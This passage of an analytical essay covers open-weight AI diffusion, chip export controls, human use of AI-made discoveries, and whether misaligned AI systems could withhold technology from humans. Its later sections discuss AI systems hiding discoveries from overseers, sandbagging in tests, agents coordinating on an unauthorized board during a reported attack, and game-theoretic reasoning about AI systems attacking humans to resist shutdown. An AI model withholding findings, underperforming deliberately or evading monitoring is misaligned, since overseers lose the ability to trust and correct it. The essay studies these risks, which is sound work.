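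Open-weight models may also catch up with a restricted one. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to people with good intentions. He wrote this in June, when GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so Uren's conclusion was premature.

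By August it was more plausible. On one benchmark for developing attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model from April, succeeded in 56. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in this skill, so an open-weight model apparently came close to matching that advance in about four months. Anthropic ran the comparison and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its warnings about the model aren't neutral. The result also covers only one benchmark, and Anthropic has released newer models since April.

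### Controls on chips

Governments can also restrict access to the chips that AI developers need. The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

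About a year ago, President Donald Trump allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not Nvidia's best. From December 2025 to May 2026, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, although some may not have been delivered.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented power could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

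On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of smuggling to China.

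It is too early to know how well the new rule works, but the old ones clearly let some chips through. Investigators have spent more than two years examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, diverted chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar Nvidia from exporting to China. He made the claim on social media, and the companies might have rented the chips abroad legally.

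Four years after the controls began, Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models and are only months behind the frontier. The controls may still have kept them from catching up completely. We can't tell how much the controls have achieved without knowing how far behind these companies would otherwise be, and the companies have also benefited from legal purchases and rentals.

### Should governments stop AI capabilities from spreading?

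The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend three measures modelled on controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

- Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, as they do with fissile material.
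- Developers would protect the parameters of their best models from theft.
- AI companies would detect and block malicious use, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

They don't expect these measures to stop a great power. Instead, they think rival powers will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control over the rest, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This resembles the preventive attacks in Bas and Coe's model, except that a rival could disrupt a training run by hacking it and would lose much less than in a war.

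Restricting AI capabilities to keep them from terrorists also leaves them with a smaller group of people, who could abuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligent AI could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Open-weight models make such a monopoly harder to keep. AISI also lists more ordinary benefits of these models. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and the developer can't change it or take it away.

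People also disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

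A lag of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models during this time to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This helps only if the fixes reach users in time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. In 2017, organisations had two months to install Microsoft's patch before the WannaCry attack. That interval may now be much shorter, at least for attackers who know how to direct the model.

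In biology, Pilz and colleagues think defenders may be unable to protect people even with better models, because designing a poison may be easier than finding a cure. This is a good reason to treat biological capabilities more strictly than hacking capabilities, where defenders can use the same models to repair their software.

Current American policy mostly restricts closed models and chips. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, according to Singh. A ban could stop American companies from openly using them, but it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

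### Is computing power like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium because both are scarce physical inputs to a dangerous technology. The comparison is good in some ways. Only a few factories, many of them in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and officials can count chips and track shipments. A large data centre is also hard to hide and easy to bomb.

But developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at a comparable rate. If algorithms for frontier models improved as fast as those for image recognition did, then four years from now 750 chips could do what about 30,000 of the same chips can do today. A fixed limit on chips would therefore allow more capable models every year. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to watch many more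 buyers.

Ordinary businesses also need large numbers of advanced chips, whereas few have any use for highly enriched uranium. The November rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend things to customers. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to enforce such an exemption they have to know what the chips are calculating. Companies can also use chips over the internet, as Chinese companies do with chips in Singapore, but nobody can use enriched uranium that way.

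The greatest difference is that a trained model is easy to copy. A government with one nuclear weapon needs more uranium or plutonium to make a second, but a thief who steals a model's parameters can make as many copies as he likes. Running them still takes chips, though far fewer than training the model did. A shortage of chips limits the use of a model much as a shortage of gunpowder limited the use of the Wampanoags' guns in King Philip's War. A country with stolen or open-weight models but few chips could run only a few copies at once, and it would need to replace the chips as they wore out.

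Chips are also a chokepoint for AI systems, but not for everything those systems make. A country with few chips might be unable to run the thousands of copies of a model that searched for a new drug, but it would need no chips to use the drug's formula once someone had sent it.

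## Can humans use and understand what AI systems discover?

A drug's formula helps another country only if somebody there can use it. Even if a developer published everything its AI systems found, people might not understand the results or have time to examine them. The best measurements of how well experts learn from superhuman programs come from board games, where records show every move and a stronger program can grade it.

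### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares how professionals played before and after the match. It analyses more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

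They graded each move with KataGo, another superhuman program. A move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance the player gave up by not choosing KataGo's move. If KataGo's move would have given a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97.

Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply once superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began departing earlier in the game from known sequences of moves. Before 2016, moves that began a new sequence scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves scored 1.11 points higher than before and other moves 0.60 points higher, so the difference almost disappeared. The gains per move are small, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

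Memorising the programs' moves can't easily explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players may have memorised some of these moves too, since a program's second choice would also score well. But play also improved between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before.

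The study has no comparison group, because every professional learned of AlphaGo at about the same time. It therefore cannot show whether the programs made players more adventurous, or whether that is why they played better. Players who practise with programs like KataGo may also learn its mistakes, and KataGo would not lower their scores for those mistakes.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of Go, suggests that players learned more from seeing a program's reasoning than from seeing only its moves. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but from late 2017 players could run comparable free programs that showed the moves under consideration and how likely each was to win. Using these programs probably helped players more than studying AlphaGo's published games, although by then players had also had more time to study those games.

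Professional Go players still lose to the best programs. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat the program KataGo in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another AI system had found. He played without a computer's help, so in this case a person learned an AI-made technique and used it to beat a superhuman program.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to people.

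AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that helped a second AI system learn to choose the same moves. They then found positions that illustrated each pattern. In one, most players would capture a piece on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side.

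Four of the world's best grandmasters tried to solve chess positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

This shows that people can learn at least some ideas that a program developed without human teaching. But the researchers compared four players with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Choosing AlphaZero's move in a puzzle also doesn't mean that a player will win more games. And because the researchers had discarded ideas they could not teach to another AI system, we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be too hard for people.

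Schut and colleagues distinguish a program's knowledge from its computing power, which helps explain why human players improved without catching up with programs. A grandmaster can learn when to regroup her pieces, but she can't examine thousands of positions a second, and tournament rules forbid her from using a program that can. Scientists have no such rule, so they can use an AI system for the parts of a problem that they can't learn to do themselves.

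### Useful results without full explanations

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds up, and its shape affects what it does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have put more than 200 million predicted shapes in a free database, which biologists can use to look for places where a drug might attach to a protein.

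A biologist can use AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape without knowing how the system reached it or how the protein folds. AlphaFold's database gives a confidence estimate for each part of the shape, and she can test the important parts in a laboratory. But a shape often doesn't reveal what a protein does, and the predictions are unreliable for parts that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data that scientists collected over decades, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

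Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, produces discoveries that are easier to inspect. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the models then build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that worked for all such grids, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, used 49. Anyone who knows enough algebra can check the new method by multiplying it out.

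The AI system AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The rule is a short piece of readable code, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and repair it. People can therefore understand some AI-made technology much better than they understand the system that made it. But AlphaEvolve's method works only where a computer can score the results.

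### The enzyme system

Biologists often have no such test. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

Scientists told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 for human review. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats near the gene for one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The row resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), but the importance of the repeats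 and of a neighbouring gene seemed to be new.

Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into ordinary laboratory bacteria and found that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them. But according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules. They don't know what the system does, or whether it can edit genes. Anyone can read about the discovery, but no one, including Anthropic, can use it for medicine yet. Finding the pattern took less than a day, but the experiments needed to make it useful could take years.

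Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He says he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account and that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told CNN he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model in training, but finds it more plausible that Anthropic's search relied more on prior knowledge and human direction than the company's account suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, according to Scripps News.

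If Mestre is right that his team found the system first, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI systems can find things people can't. But in that case, Anthropic could not have kept the system from other biologists for long, because Mestre could have published his own account. Independent discovery may be common in this field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

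The dispute could also make scientists less willing to share their work with AI systems. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many may now hesitate to enter unpublished results.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians can check a result without doing experiments, so they might be able to use AI discoveries in mathematics sooner than scientists can use discoveries that need experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

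Anyone can read the 722 AI-written math papers that OpenAI released and reuse them under an open-source licence, but only OpenAI can ask the model that wrote them new questions. OpenAI also withheld the prompts it used, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He was questioning how the model had produced the proofs. Mathematicians can check the manuscripts even if OpenAI never releases the model, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found.

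People soon found mistakes in the AI-produced proofs that OpenAI published. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The most famous claims will take longer to check. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI published the manuscripts, and International Business Times notes that reviewing a major result usually takes months or years.

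Engadget says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, while International Business Times says the group did not endorse them. The second account fits better with the fact that OpenAI had consulted the group about how to publish the work.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. According to Techno-Science, about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean version and about 216 still depend on human checking.

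To use Lean, somebody has to write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. A sign error that broke the argument would make the check fail.

But Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then easy to prove, and Lean will accept the proof, although the original problem remains unsolved. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but she can skip the steps in between, which may run to thousands of lines. She also has to find out whether the result is new and important, since Lean checks neither.

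A proof can show that a theorem is true without helping people understand why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Georges Gonthier completed a fully machine-checked proof in 2005. Mathematicians no longer doubt the theorem, but they still have no short proof that makes it clear why four colours are enough.

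People can use a theorem even if they don't understand its proof. Computer scientists have shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, the best known fast methods for several problems can't be improved, given a standard assumption about what computers can do. A correct proof of the conjecture would establish this for all of those problems, even if no human could follow it.

But mathematicians often learn more from a proof than from the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem has few direct uses, but the methods Andrew Wiles developed to prove it in the 1990s have helped solve other problems. People can get this benefit from the OpenAI manuscripts only if they understand them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Mathematicians can ask other AI systems to explain the rest, though a weaker system may make mistakes when explaining proofs it could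 not have found.

### Too much to read

A few hours of computing can produce a manuscript that takes a specialist weeks to understand. If each of the 722 manuscripts took two weeks, one specialist would need about 28 years to understand them all. A hundred specialists could finish in less than four months, but they would have to put aside their own work, and the model could produce more manuscripts in the meantime.

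Software companies already have trouble reviewing code as fast as AI writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

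Not all of this growth was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised developers' output by about 46%. They can't be sure of the exact size of this effect because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because the number of developers grew too, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Human review fell and automated review replaced part of it:

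| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes more than tripled. The number that a human reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, and the number that got a written comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The company's employees were reading more code but knew less about what they were adding to their products.

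The company's products didn't get obviously worse. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix bugs soon after adding AI-written code than to add new features. These measures could miss security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in a few years. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may not see the same growth in output or the same pressure on reviewers.

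Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by humans working with AI received no explicit review before people closed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they used such agents, so AI can't fully explain why their work gets little review.

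Automated review can reduce the amount of checking people have to do, as Lean does in mathematics. But Lean's kernel applies fixed rules that people can inspect, and a theorem states exactly what its proof must show. Most software has no such exact statement of what it should do. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the code, or help conceal them. A company that accepts the code anyway can still use it, but when the code fails, the company may have no one on staff who knows how it works.

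## Could AI systems in conflict with humans withhold technology?

If AI systems produce more than people can read, people might not notice when something is missing. This matters little if the systems share their owners' goals, because they then have no reason to leave anything out. But a group of AI systems pursuing its own goals might withhold a discovery that would help humans control it, or one that it planned to use in a surprise attack.

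### Goldstein's argument about war

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, examines when a conflict between AI systems and humans would become violent. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes three assumptions about the AI systems:

- Their goals conflict with human goals.
- They can reason strategically, which means predicting what others will do and planning accordingly.
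- They are roughly as powerful as humans.

Humans could easily control much weaker AI systems, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans. With enough resources, a single system, a group of copies or a coalition of different systems could fight a war without having a government.

Goldstein defends the first assumption partly by arguing that developers train AI systems and can't write goals into them directly, so a system may learn a goal they did not intend. He adds that power and resources help with almost any goal, so even systems with harmless-sounding goals could compete with humans for them. Katja Grace doubts that this follows. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she argues that a system could work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She also points out that someone who cares most about winning their current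 timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better later. A system with such short-term goals would also have little reason to save up discoveries. An AI group that withheld technology for long would therefore need long-term goals as well as goals that differ from its owners'.

In Goldstein's bargaining model, the two sides divide a pot of resources. A war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with probability *p*, its expected share from war is *p*(1 − *d*) of the original pot, and the humans' is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With an even chance of winning and a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. Goldstein's main explanations for why they might still fight are that they may disagree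 about who would win and that they may not trust each other to keep a bargain.

Trust is hard when one side is gaining power, as in Bas and Coe's model of preventive war. If humans expect *p* to rise, they may attack while they still have a good chance of winning, or the AI systems may expect this and attack first. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift towards AI systems: they improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve one another. Sudden gains worry him most, because the two sides may be able to adjust a bargain to gradual change.

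Some bargains would themselves shift power between humans and AI systems. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would become weaker at once, and humans who let AI systems improve themselves would soon become relatively weaker. An agreement to share a new weapon would also shift power, because the side that handed over the design would have less to bargain with afterwards.

Goldstein doesn't consider whether humans would also get the technology that AI systems make, although this would change the size of the power shift. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and the two sides start equal. If the AI side doubles its strength with a new technology, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If humans get half of that improvement, the AI side's chance rises only to 57 per cent, and if humans get all of it, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

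But sharing restores the balance only if the technology is equally useful to both sides. Goldstein notes that biological weapons may not affect AI systems. In that case, even full access to a pathogen would not help humans defend themselves unless they also had a vaccine. He also expects the AI systems themselves to improve, which would help humans only if they had comparable systems willing to work for them.

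Withholding a technology could also make the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a secret technology raises the AI side's chance from 50 to 80 per cent, while humans still believe it is 50. If war would again destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI side expects to get 64 per cent of the pot from fighting and humans expect 40, so no division can satisfy both. If the AI side revealed the technology and humans believed it, they would expect only 16 per cent from war and should accept a much worse deal. The AI side would therefore have a reason to reveal the technology to get better terms, unless the technology worked only by surprise. But humans might think the AI side was bluffing. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and that there are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to judge by.

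His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow and restrictions on AI systems improving other AI systems. He also suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could have recognisable limits, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. Developers could make it harder for AI systems to act together by varying their designs. He also recommends trade between humans and AI systems, which Salib and Goldstein (2026) discuss in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

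### Making a discovery unseen

To withhold a technology, an AI group would have to discover it without people noticing and keep it from the group's owners and from AI systems outside the group. If the technology was a physical product, the group would also have to build it before using it.

Research takes computing power, and Salib and Goldstein point out that humans currently own all the computers. Owners can record what their machines are doing, limit how much computing power each system uses, and switch systems off. Unexplained computing time could therefore expose a long secret research project.

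An AI system could more easily leave out something it found during its assigned work. When Anthropic's Claude agents searched for new enzymes, they examined more than 200,000 and passed 20 to human scientists. There is no sign that they held anything back. But if they had left out an important enzyme, the scientists could not have found out by studying the 20. Checking a random thousand of the rest would have given them only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it.

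An AI group that kept an interesting database pattern to itself, though, would have only a promising guess, not a technology, until someone did the experiments. The group would have an easier time in mathematics and software, where it could test many of its ideas on a computer.

These obstacles would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research. In an automated laboratory, an AI group might be able to run experiments that no person watched. If AI systems also decided how to use the computers and wrote the reports on their own work, humans would still own the computers but would know much less about how they were used.

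### Keeping it from owners and rivals

An AI group also has to store what it discovers. Copies of a current AI model don't automatically remember what other copies have done, so a copy that discovers something has to record it for the others to use. The record would probably be on a computer that people own and can search. Developers also routinely replace old models with new ones, as Salib and Goldstein note. To keep a secret for years, the group would have to rely on later models, which might have different goals.

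People can also question copies of a model separately. If each of a hundred copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing a secret, there would be only a 0.6 per cent chance that all of them kept it. But identical copies are not independent and may give the same answer for the same reasons, so questioning a hundred might reveal little more than questioning one. Salib and Goldstein treat copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate.

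Developers can also look inside an AI system, as Schut and colleagues did when they extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero's neural network. But AlphaZero was not trying to hide anything, and their method wouldn't find a discovery that a system had written in a file but never learned in training.

If AI systems withheld a discovery, another company's AI systems might make the same one, and that company could sell it. Rival suppliers similarly undermined colonial bans on selling guns. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AI systems, argues that AI systems would need protection from one another as well as from humans. If so, some AI systems might be willing to help humans against the others.

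Humans could lose this help if one AI system became far better than the others, because the others might not be able to make the same discoveries. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI system to match humans at most work could discourage investment in competitors. Rival systems might also cooperate with the AI group, or keep what they discover to themselves. Competition between AI companies therefore protects humans best when several companies have similarly capable systems that don't share goals that conflict with human ones.

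### Building it

If the withheld technology were a weapon or a machine, the AI group would need materials, tools and somewhere to build it. People run most of the world's mines, factories and laboratories, so workers and suppliers might notice an unusual order, and governments already monitor some dangerous materials. A program for breaking into computers would need no factory, so these checks would do less to stop it.

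Salib and Goldstein say that humans are still much better than AI systems at most tasks that involve handling complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this advantage to last very long. If AI systems ran automated factories and transport, they would need less human help to build something, and fewer people would be able to notice.

AI systems may take over much of research before they run much of production. In that period, an AI group could keep a new drug from humans by not reporting it, but it would struggle to build a new physical weapon for itself. Withholding technology would deprive humans of its benefits without giving the AI group much physical power. This could be more dangerous later, when the group could also build what it had kept secret.

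### Evidence from tests and a real attack

Some AI systems have deliberately performed worse than they could. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which Salib and Goldstein cite, Meinke and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems along with documents implying that developers would remove some of the models' abilities if they scored high. Some models scored lower than when the documents gave them a reason to do well.

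These models were hiding an ordinary skill, and the researchers already knew the right answers. The test shows that a model may conceal an ability when it has a reason to, but not that any model has kept a discovery secret. The researchers also created the conflict between scoring well and keeping the ability, so the test doesn't measure how often models underperform in normal use.

Developers can sometimes recover an ability that a model is hiding. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that further training on a few good examples often restored abilities that models had been trained to hide. This would be harder if a model were hiding a discovery humans didn't know about, because nobody would have an example of the right answer to train on.

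The July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems is evidence that AI systems can act together without permission. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This makes Goldstein's assumption that AI systems could act collectively more plausible. It also suggests that owners can't assume agents they mean to isolate will stay isolated. But METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, a much narrower aim than gathering secret technology to use against humans. The agents also left enough of a record for investigators to count their messages.

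Neither finding is evidence of a hidden store of technology. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exists, since people would not hear of a discovery that an AI group had successfully hidden. It is somewhat better evidence that AI systems haven't secretly built large machines or weapons, which would be harder to hide than a file.

### Could trade be better than conflict?

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can take whatever the system makes, and can retrain or delete the system. An AI system with goals of its own would therefore gain little by reporting a cure for cancer it had found. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment wouldn't deter such a system from withholding it, because the system would already expect its owner to shut it down.

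They model the conflict as a game in which humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack. An attack means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. The table gives the payoffs, first when the two sides can't make enforceable deals and then when they can.

| Choices | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
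|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, so more than 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

Without trade, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking no matter what the other does. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If the other side doesn't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

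Salib and Goldstein argue that a ban on deleting AI systems wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose the law lets humans make AI systems work for them but requires somewhat better treatment. AI systems will obey only if this arrangement gives them more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans will prefer it to leaving the systems alone only if they get more than 3,000. If the two sides have 5,000 to divide, humans can give AI systems 1,500 and keep 3,500. If they have only 3,999, there isn't enough to satisfy both. AI systems may also doubt that humans will keep a promise to give up so much.

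Instead, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI system could then sell a vaccine in return for computing power. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but it couldn't enforce an AI system's promise not to destroy humanity, because there might be no court left if the system broke it. A long series of small deals also gives each side more to lose by attacking.

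Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany traded with each other and still went to war in 1914. AI systems may also respond to incentives differently from people. Grace says in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even very bad people usually avoid doing terrible things because it isn't in their interest, but she expects incentives to restrain a narrower range of goals in more capable AI systems.

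The result also depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple calculation and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But this is true only if both sides are extremely patient. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth a fraction *v* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *v*), which is more than 5,000 only if *v* is above 0.9994.

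A small risk that trade will end has the same effect. If that risk is more than 0.06 per cent per trade, or about 20 per cent per year with one trade a day, attacking is worth more than trading even to a perfectly patient side. The payoffs are illustrative, and if each trade brought larger gains, trading would remain the better choice at a higher risk. Still, AI systems that expected humans to take away their rights within a few months might prefer to attack.

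Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack is better off attacking too. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 9,000, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their model allows both war and peace. They think legal rights could help the two sides settle on peace by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

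*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game between an AI system and human authorities. Peace is possible if the AI system's expected payoff is higher from cooperation than from confrontation. Otherwise, only conflict is possible. A secret weapon would raise the system's expected payoff from confrontation, so withholding technology could make peace impossible even if trade stayed as profitable as before.

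### Objections to giving AI systems rights

If AI systems had the right to own and sell their discoveries, they would also have a legal right to withhold them, because a seller must be free to refuse a sale. They would have good reason to sell drugs to humans, but less reason to sell weapons or tools that made AI systems easier to control. People with nothing to offer in exchange might not get any of these products.

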